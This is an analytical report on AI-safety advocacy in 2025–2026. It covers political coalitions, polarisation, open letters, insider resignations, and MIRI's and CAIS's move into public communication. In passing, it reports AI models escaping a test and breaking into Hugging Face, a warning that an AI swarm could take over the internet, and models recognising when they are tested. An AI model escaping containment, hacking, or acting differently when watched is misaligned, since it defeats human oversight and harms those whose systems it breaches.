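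The experiment lasted a month before Humans First announced that it was an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", to be led by the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The new identity did not satisfy critics on the right. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused the group of posing as conservative while using "a leftist network" to set up protests against data centres.

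It also worried people on the left. Before a protest against a data centre that Humans First was co-hosting, some progressives wrote to the local organiser that they feared the group supported white nationalism and attacks on women's rights, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The organiser tried to keep attention on the data centre. It is easier for people who object to one another to hold a single protest together than to run an organisation together.

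The Future of Life Institute has kept its allies in separate groups and asked them to share a platform. It issued 33 principles in March 2026, and in September it brought Bannon and Bernie Sanders to the same all-day event in Washington, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). Everyone has to compromise less under this arrangement. Sanders, for example, can speak beside Bannon without defending Bannon's views on immigration.

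### Would partisan support hurt the cause?

Some advocates want strictly bipartisan messages because they fear that AI will become as partisan as climate change. In the late 1990s, American Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had begun. A decade later, Democrats were far more likely to say so. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found signs that Republicans had become sceptical partly in reaction to what prominent Democrats said. If AI works the same way, every Democrat who adopts the cause may drive away some Republicans. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) reported in July that Democrats were already running for office on AI safety platforms.

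Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, took the other side on 30 November in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026). He argues that a politician who adopts an already popular cause gains support without making the cause less popular. His main examples are Trump's retreats on tariffs and the federal operation in Minneapolis, both unpopular policies that had drawn fierce partisan criticism. He also recalls right-wingers who said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him about surveillance cameras. Lovely thinks Trump may be the only person who can secure a freeze, and that he will act only if the issue becomes much more prominent. Many of the largest audiences belong to partisans, so Lovely wants advocates to support groups on both the left and the right.

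Lovely's examples show that partisan attacks can make a president back down, but not what happens to opinion among the president's voters over ten years, which is what worries people who remember what happened with climate change. He also limits his claim to issues as popular and prominent as AI regulation is now. Regulation is popular, but hardly anyone chose a candidate because of AI in November, so a party leader could probably still change many supporters' minds about regulation.

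The polling evidence is mixed. In the September AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too quickly, but the parties barely differed on human control. Researchers would need to repeat the same questions for several years to learn whether the first gap is growing.

The 2025 moratorium fight is more encouraging for Lovely. Republican senators heard from Bannon, Davis and their own governors, while Democrats heard from unions and consumer groups, and neither side had to adopt the other's language. Partisan campaigning on both sides at once is different from letting the issue become identified with one party. Advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years also have less reason to worry about polarisation that might take a decade to develop. But any treaty or regulator they win would have to survive later changes of government.

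### Agreeing on what to build

After the moratorium failed, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, said it was easy for the coalition "to agree on what we don't want". Passing a law is harder, partly because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and partly because the allies want different things. Paxton wants Texas to remain a "light touch" state. The ministers want faster progress, while Bannon signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

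International agreements divide them further. Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, called for a binding treaty on AI in his 2024 World Day of Peace message. American nationalists tend to distrust treaties and the United Nations. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told AP that everyone in the conservative movement "agrees we need to beat China", but a ban on superintelligence would need China's cooperation. Bannon can support such a ban at home without explaining how anyone would enforce it in China.

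Advocates of an AI treaty need support from the right, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of senators to approve a treaty. Their best precedent is Reagan's 1987 missile treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5. Many conservatives had opposed arms control for years, but it was harder for them to accuse Reagan of weakness than it would have been to accuse a Democrat.

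## Researchers and company employees as public advocates

People expect researchers to understand AI, so researchers who warn about it start with some trust, as Reagan did on defence. They could lose that trust if the public comes to see them as campaigners, or as employees advertising a product.

### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and four colleagues gave each of 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts by him. One post reported a recent finding, another described the risks of climate change, and a third discussed the pros and cons of different policies. The fourth called for action without naming a policy. The fifth called for limits on carbon emissions from coal-fired power stations, and the sixth called for more nuclear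 power stations.

Only the post about nuclear power made Wilson noticeably less credible, and even that post did not reduce trust in climate scientists as a group. The post about coal was just as specific, so naming a policy was evidently not enough to damage Wilson's credibility. Readers may have disliked nuclear power. However, the experiment measured reactions to one post by a stranger, and a real scientist who campaigns for years will also have opponents trying to discredit them.

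Backing a politician is riskier. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, the economist Floyd Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans, telling some about the endorsement and others about the journal's new page design. *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023) reports that Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted Nature much less, were much less likely to request its articles on vaccines, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters barely changed their views. Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate, though the survey took place after the election. Nature's editors replied that they would still endorse candidates when necessary.

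Surveys show the public is divided on whether scientists should get involved in policy. In October 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, while 48% wanted them to stick to establishing facts. About two-thirds of Democrats favored an active role, and about two-thirds of Republicans wanted scientists to stick to facts. In a survey of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025, 83% wanted scientists to communicate with the public, but only 52% wanted them more involved in making policy.

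AI researchers therefore probably lose little trust when they describe a danger. They risk losing more if they back a policy their audience dislikes, and if they back a party, they may lose the trust of the other party's voters. But these studies mostly concern climate and medicine, where scientists do not usually make what they warn about.

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found in 2016 that people thought a climate researcher who urged others to save energy was less credible if the researcher's own carbon footprint was large. AI company staff who warn about superintelligence while helping to build it invite the same objection, as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued in 2023.

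### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause in March 2023. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, and it eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. No company paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the call, which made it easy for critics to say he had wanted his competitors to wait for him.

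Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, because he thought a pause in America would not stop developers in China. He left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of that month, he and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed too.

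The second letter warned of a danger without asking the company heads to do anything in particular, so they could sign it and carry on exactly as before. Their signatures gave the warning more authority, since critics could no longer dismiss it as the view of people who didn't understand the technology.

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have been a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that safety researchers could have done little with the extra time because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but governments could have used the time to train inspectors and write rules. Three years later, AI company employees were still complaining that the world lacked the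 means to slow AI development.

Other researchers criticized the letters. The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four responded that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

That October, Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Hinton answered that his own departure from Google did not fit this explanation. LeCun also had an interest in the dispute, since Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from rules against doing so.

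### Experts on the payroll

The argument about motives is hard to settle because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. Critics suspect these companies of raising alarm to advertise their products or to achieve regulatory capture, but the companies could just as well gain from reassurance, which keeps regulators away. Staff usually own shares, so their savings depend on their company's success.

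Outsiders can check some of the warnings for themselves. Vincent Conitzer, an academic computer scientist, wanted to know whether AI can build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how he asked an ordinary commercial model to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The model did so without further help, and then improved the result when asked. The new model was poor, but Conitzer had only an ordinary user's computing power and no access to unreleased systems. It matters more what happens when a company's best internal model tries the same thing with far more computing power, and only people inside the companies can see that.

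Conitzer thinks many of the employees raising the alarm are entirely sincere, but he does not rest his argument on that impression. He also wonders whether any company would advertise its product by describing how much damage it could do. Independent experts can accept the same incidents as real and draw milder conclusions. Security specialists told Scientific American that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

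One way to judge a paid expert's statement is to ask whether the expert loses anything by making it. This test is imperfect, because people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, but it helps in assessing accusations of hype.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo's warning about OpenAI deserved attention because he risked a large financial loss to remain free to criticise the company. He resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

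In May, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the company's exit agreements in Vox the same week. Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise not to criticise it and said it would not take away their shares.

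Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They wanted companies to drop agreements that barred staff from criticizing them over risks, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

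The departures changed how OpenAI treated people who left. They also helped make the case for the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 the following year. There is no sign that the departures slowed OpenAI's research. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and was still there in 2026, when he signed the next large letter.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026). The statement's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 signatories, and the total eventually passed 1,300.

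This time the best-known signatories were company leaders. They included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen (OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer), and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Pachocki and Chen signed by name two years after OpenAI staff had anonymously asked for permission to warn people.

The statement says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

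The letter's signatories said only that society "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report by CNN, described the letter as urging the government to slow AI. The wording was acceptable both to people who wanted a treaty next month and to people who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary, which helps explain how the letter got so many names.

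Some signatories went further than the letter in comments they published alongside it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate rather than wait for the government. The letter contained no promise to do so, so signing it did not commit the executives' companies to anything.

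### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By early September the mood inside the companies was already changing. OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had described AI as speeding into a frightening phase. On 8 September Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, publicly wondered whether things were "moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

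A few hours later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

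Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises Coxon's complaint as that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under. Coxon did not call the work fake. Researchers see the hazards and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

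The posts passed 100 million views overnight and 115 million by the next day. By 13 September they had 169 million, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation posts, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, an article on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026). That would put Leike's total at about six million. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people was smaller. Coxon was a more junior figure than Leike, who had led a well-known team, so the summer's hacking incidents probably did more than Coxon's position to make people listen.

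Axios established that Coxon left Anthropic without any shares in the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. He had been there for only four months, and staff must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but he had accused both companies, and a real slowdown would presumably make those shares less valuable.

Coxon's evidence was weaker than his sacrifice might suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure would lead to. He described models that routinely recognise when people are testing them, but he released no documents and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. His posts offered an informed judgement about where the race was heading, and readers had to decide how far to trust it.

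Some news reports made him sound better placed than he was. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) suggested that he had spent three years at Anthropic. His work on pretraining supports part of his case, since people who do that work know how hard the companies are pushing to make models more capable, but it gave him less reason to know how well the safeguards worked.

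### Colleagues and chief executives agree

Companies usually play down a resignation like this, but several current and former Anthropic employees joined in the warning (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). The most senior was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. He estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

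The estimate got more attention than the remark about the plan, but the remark was more informative. Nobody can check a personal probability of extinction, while Hubinger was among the few people who would know whether the company had a plan for its most important safety problem.

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. On 12 September he called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His essay's reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his proposal, companies could continue training but would take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

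The plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to the first immediately, promising outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they could check its practices and report incidents. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would need government help because of competition law. The third was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including ways to verify it.

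Altman agreed the same day on the need to pace the frontier, and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic buys a lot of data-centre capacity from Musk. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things he said would not happen, and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel).

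Coxon's resignation probably affected when Amodei spoke, and how many people noticed, more than what he believed. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, but Anthropic had already raised the possibility of slowing or pausing in June, and Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Amodei also took the essay's main phrase from the employees' letter. Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon.

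### What changed afterwards

Most of the changes that followed were promises by companies.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promised access for outside evaluators | None |
| 23 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence | None unless it passes |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices | None |
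| November | Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and outlined possible legislation | None |
| 31 December | Deadline for companies to hire outside safety auditors | An agreement with the White House |

Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns on 9 September and said he would soon introduce his bill. The bill would have been hard to draft from scratch in two weeks, so the resignation more likely gave him an occasion to announce it than the idea for it.

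The accord was closer to what the companies had asked for. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The accord's title refers to "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Trump unveiled an executive order the same day, and the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

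In early December the companies accepted the deadline for auditors and set January dates for standards on controlling AI and for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These steps are more specific than anything that followed the 2023 letters. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one voluntary promise under competitive pressure.

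The huge audience did not turn into a movement either, judging by the tiny walkout rally at OpenAI's headquarters six weeks later.

### Should safety staff speak while employed?

Hubinger's reply revived an argument among safety researchers about what they owe the public while a company pays them. Almost all of them will say that AI is risky, but far fewer say they would like every company to stop, including their own, and that they continue only because others will.

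Advocates of speaking out think this difference matters a great deal to politicians. A lawmaker who hears a company say it fears extinction, but never hears it ask to be stopped, may conclude that it doesn't mean what it says. Cheerful interviews about alignment research can also mislead listeners into assuming that the scientists have things under control. If the work helps justify the race while the researchers keep their doubts private, they are contributing to safetywashing. On this view, a researcher should at least mention in each interview that the whole situation is reckless, and should consider leaving if the company forbids it.

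Researchers who prefer discretion reply that this is normal at a large company. Press offices often approve interviews in advance, and some insist on editing podcasts. An employee who embarrasses the company will probably lose permission to speak long before losing the job. The greater danger is that senior managers start to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them about training methods or releases. These researchers would rather circulate a frank memo inside the company, where colleagues will read it and no journalist can turn it into a headline. They also doubt that an unknown employee will get much public attention when people have already heard from Hinton.

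Coxon's audience is strong evidence against that last point, but it is weaker evidence about employees, since people were interested in him partly because he had quit. The worry about managers is more serious, and the events of 2026 do not resolve it. Hubinger kept his job after saying that his employer had no plan, but his chief executive largely agreed with him. An employee who publicly demanded that Anthropic stop training models would be contradicting Amodei, who opposes a pause, and might be treated less favorably.

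Fear can also keep people quieter than their employers require. Some former staff recall being nervous about saying anything in public even when they couldn't name a likely punishment, or when they were nearly ready to leave anyway. The July letter may have helped, because a junior researcher takes less risk in repeating something that the company's chief scientist has signed.

### Staying or leaving

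An employee who stays can influence research and releases through work like that of safety teams, and keeps seeing models the public doesn't know about. Someone who leaves can criticise the company freely and is much harder to accuse of promoting it.

| | Gave up | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | His job, and for a time the prospect of keeping most of his family's wealth | His freedom to criticise OpenAI |
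| Jan Leike, 2024 | His job leading a team at OpenAI | A career in AI safety, at Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | His job and his first Anthropic shares | His OpenAI shares |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Nothing known | His job and access at Anthropic |

The value of staying depends heavily on the job. A safety researcher who leaves may be replaced by someone less worried, and the company loses a person who might have objected at the right moment. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he had less influence over safety to lose. His departure also removed a skilled person from the AI race, though Anthropic can presumably hire another.

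An employee can draw attention by resigning only once, and what they know about the company soon goes out of date. By the spring of 2027 Anthropic will have models that Coxon has never seen. He can go on explaining how the race feels from the inside, but journalists will have to ask somebody who stayed about the latest systems. The hundredth resignation is also unlikely to attract as much attention as the first few.

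If most alignment researchers at one company left together and gave the same reason, politicians might find it hard to ignore. But companies could describe much of their ordinary work as alignment, since making a chatbot follow instructions is partly a safety problem and partly an engineering one. Staff who do that work often aren't especially afraid of superintelligence and would have no reason to leave. The company might then tell lawmakers that its safety team was as large as ever.

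Outside evaluators with employee-like access could make the choice between insider and outsider advocacy less stark. They would see internal models without owning shares in the company, and reporting problems would be their job. Their independence will depend on who pays them, what they may publish and whether the company can end their access.

The law offers limited help to employees who want to speak out while keeping their jobs. SB 53 protects staff who tell California's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a catastrophic danger, but it does not protect posts on X. It also covers only people whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify.

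## Research organisations that turned to public communication

A research organisation that wants to address the public has to hire different people, persuade its donors and drop some of the work it was known for, whereas a researcher who quits an AI company can start campaigning the next day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed the most. It spent half its budget on research in 2024 and half on outreach in 2025. The Center for AI Safety and 80,000 Hours sought larger audiences while keeping more of their earlier work, and the AI Futures Project turned its forecasts into a story.

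### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment. It began a new research programme in 2017. In 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

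The public's reaction in 2023 surprised MIRI's leaders. That March, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs in TIME magazine. MIRI reports that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. Later that year Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking each guest to estimate the probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it expected every other plan to do worse.

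Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that regulators and company leaders needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. She also doubted that regulation would make much progress within one to three years. Nearly three years later, no country has agreed to the halt that MIRI wants.

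### A slow first year

MIRI published its communications strategy in May 2024. The main audience was policymakers and their advisers. Several people had told Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, to be more diplomatic. She explained that the team would not, because many organisations agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so nobody was making the blunt case. She accepted that officials might stop inviting MIRI as a result. The team also decided not to organise protests, and hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky.

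According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, MIRI hired three people to join a team of two, but the staff could not agree on how to persuade people. Senior staff had spent years watching clever readers misunderstand their arguments, while the new writers were used to teaching ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's methods. The team missed its 2024 launch dates for a new website, and some members were disappointed by how little they had published.

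Journalists' interest also declined in 2024, just as the new staff arrived. The year before, they had wanted more interviews than MIRI could give.

### What MIRI cut

MIRI's *Financial Statements*, which outside auditors checked, show how quickly its spending changed.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Outreach | $1.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.5 million | $2.1 million |
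| Total spending | $6.5 million | $7.7 million |
| Advertising (included above) | $250 | $350,309 |
| Income from book sales and royalties | $6,272 | $377,593 |

Alignment research probably fell more steeply than the first line shows, because MIRI counts most of its policy work as research. MIRI did not have to grow much to make the change. It had already spent about $7.7 million in 2020, when it mainly did technical work.

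The clearest loss was the agent foundations team, which studied the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. One commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) had written an open letter against dropping the team. After talking to the researchers, the commenter decided not to publish it, because the researchers would be better off raising their own money than working for an organisation that had lost hope in their research. MIRI still supports a little alignment work, and the notes to its accounts still describe its method as studying the "mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

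### The book as a bet

In 2025 MIRI built most of its communications around one book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This was a gamble for a small organisation, since a book takes a long time to produce and Yudkowsky and Soares could not know what would be in the AI news when it came out. They did not expect to profit, and MIRI (2025) says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, with the year's income from it at about a tenth of outreach spending.

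The book reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list. Its endorsers included Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and a retired three-star general. Reviewers were sharply divided. Clara Collier, in Asterisk magazine, called it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. She objected that their conclusions had barely changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky expected a very different kind of AI.

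Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, answered this criticism in the discussion of its fundraising appeal, saying that the type of AI had never been central to the argument. Sabien argued that it is hard to make any sufficiently powerful system care about people, and harder still if developers grow the system through training instead of designing each part. Collier had suggested that models trained on human writing might absorb human values, and Sabien referred readers to the book's online supplement on that point. Another participant replied that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies", and that the stronger claim depends on how real systems work.

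MIRI used to answer objections like this partly by publishing technical papers. It now does little alignment research, so it has fewer new results to cite, and sceptics can more easily treat it as a campaign group with a fixed conclusion.

### How much the book changed

MIRI says that interviews with the two authors have had millions of views. A view means that a video started playing. To influence policy, a viewer would have to watch enough to understand the argument, believe it, still believe it months later, and do something that a decision-maker noticed. People drop out at each stage, and publishers usually don't measure how many.

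Some of MIRI's evidence concerns the later stages. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking, but MIRI did not name them, so nobody else can check this. Representative Brad Sherman's behaviour is better evidence. He held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026, and referred to the book the following month when he announced legislation on keeping AI controllable. MIRI (2026) noted that Sherman's proposal was for a domestic law, whereas MIRI thinks international coordination is necessary.

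MIRI has also helped to measure the effect of one of its talks. Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026, and the physicist Greg Kestin put objections to him on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the paired answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the talk. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

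Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts find the argument unconvincing, but the result is relevant to a campaign that needs the support of officials' technical advisers.

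The survey has weaknesses that Kestin and Soares mostly acknowledge. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. They answered the second survey straight after the event, perhaps feeling some pressure to agree. Soares also gave the talk himself. MIRI wrote in its summer newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), that the talk "made waves" according to a survey, but did not mention that Soares had co-written the survey. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later or asked whether anyone had contacted a politician.

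In December 2025, nearly two years after announcing its new strategy, MIRI said it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication were working.

### The meeting with Bernie Sanders

MIRI's best claim to influence concerns Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed at MIRI's offices in Berkeley in February 2026. Sanders released a nine-minute video of the conversation, and a two-minute extract spread widely on X. On 30 April he hosted an online forum on AI as an existential threat, where he told viewers that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of it. In September he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence.

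The order of events fits the idea that MIRI persuaded Sanders, but he had already discussed AI's dangers in public with Geoffrey Hinton and, in December 2025, called for a moratorium on new data centres. Transformer argues that he was a natural ally because he has spent his career opposing unaccountable billionaires. His draft bill quoted the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. MIRI probably influenced his focus on extinction and treaties more than his opposition to the industry.

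The video's reach also depended on Sanders, who has a far larger following than MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares explained a hard subject to one politician, as an insider would.

MIRI's other policy work gets less notice. Its governance team has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. No government has adopted the draft, though negotiators would need something like it if their leaders ever agreed to a halt. The team has also studied how inspectors might enforce such an agreement by tracking AI chips, checking that nobody is using them for large training runs, and testing what models can do. Members of the team joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice, and one spoke to scientific advisers of the UN secretary-general. Bourgon testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee.

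### Donors, and a wider range of subjects

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and was unsure how many of its old supporters would pay for communications. Some potential donors asked which past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. Sabien replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk" and that MIRI tries many unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one, so donors who want to buy a specific result should give MIRI less. The reply was candid, but it gave donors little to judge except MIRI's own opinion.

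MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. About 350 donors, more than half of them new, gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, over five times what those 350 or so donors had given together. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, were both early investors in Anthropic, one of the companies that MIRI wants governments to stop.

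MIRI assesses its own progress differently on different occasions. In a December 2025 fundraising newsletter, it wrote that "the mission is going well" (MIRI (2025)), but in the longer appeal it said it was too early to assess the book with confidence. On its history page, it admits that its earlier efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

By March 2026 MIRI's communications team had grown from 5 people to 13. In the spring they started AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary on subjects that include jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hopes that people who come to read about these subjects will also read its views on extinction. This approach differs from the single blunt message of 2024 and resembles the "side roads" that John Sherman recommends. It may attract people who would never open a book about the end of the world, but they may not go on to read about extinction.

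MIRI has also moved closer to protest. Soares spoke at the Stop the AI Race rally in March 2026, and MIRI used its summer newsletter to tell readers where to register for the July march.

### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) began in 2022 as a research group and still does research. It became known to the public through its one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, which took little to produce compared with a book. The statement also turned out to be useful to pollsters, who can ask people whether they agree with it. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, but in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Unlike counting signatures, repeating the same poll question can show whether opinion is changing.

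US law limits how much lobbying charities can do, and Bourgon acknowledged that this restricted MIRI. CAIS set up a separate organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, which co-sponsored California's SB 1047. The bill's opponents pointed out that CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety and might gain from the law. Hendrycks gave up his shares. His investments would have drawn less scrutiny if he had only published papers.

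CAIS then hired Sherman, the former television producer, to reach people who don't read research. Sherman said he had known nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article. His job ended after little more than two weeks because of the podcast clips about burning down laboratories. According to Transformer, CAIS said that such language did not fit its values. Sherman said he had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned of the danger.

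CAIS and MIRI made opposite choices about message discipline. Duleba wanted writers who were excellent communicators, used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook, and she found so few that hiring was slow. CAIS chose someone who already had his own audience and style, and it became associated with everything he had said to that audience.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) continued to write for non-specialists after the episode. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* says that readers need no technical background. The same issue presents the Remote Labor Index, which CAIS built with the company Scale AI to test whether AI can complete real paid projects done on computers. Research of this kind gives journalists a reason to quote CAIS even if they disagree with it about extinction.

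### Careers advice and a story about 2027

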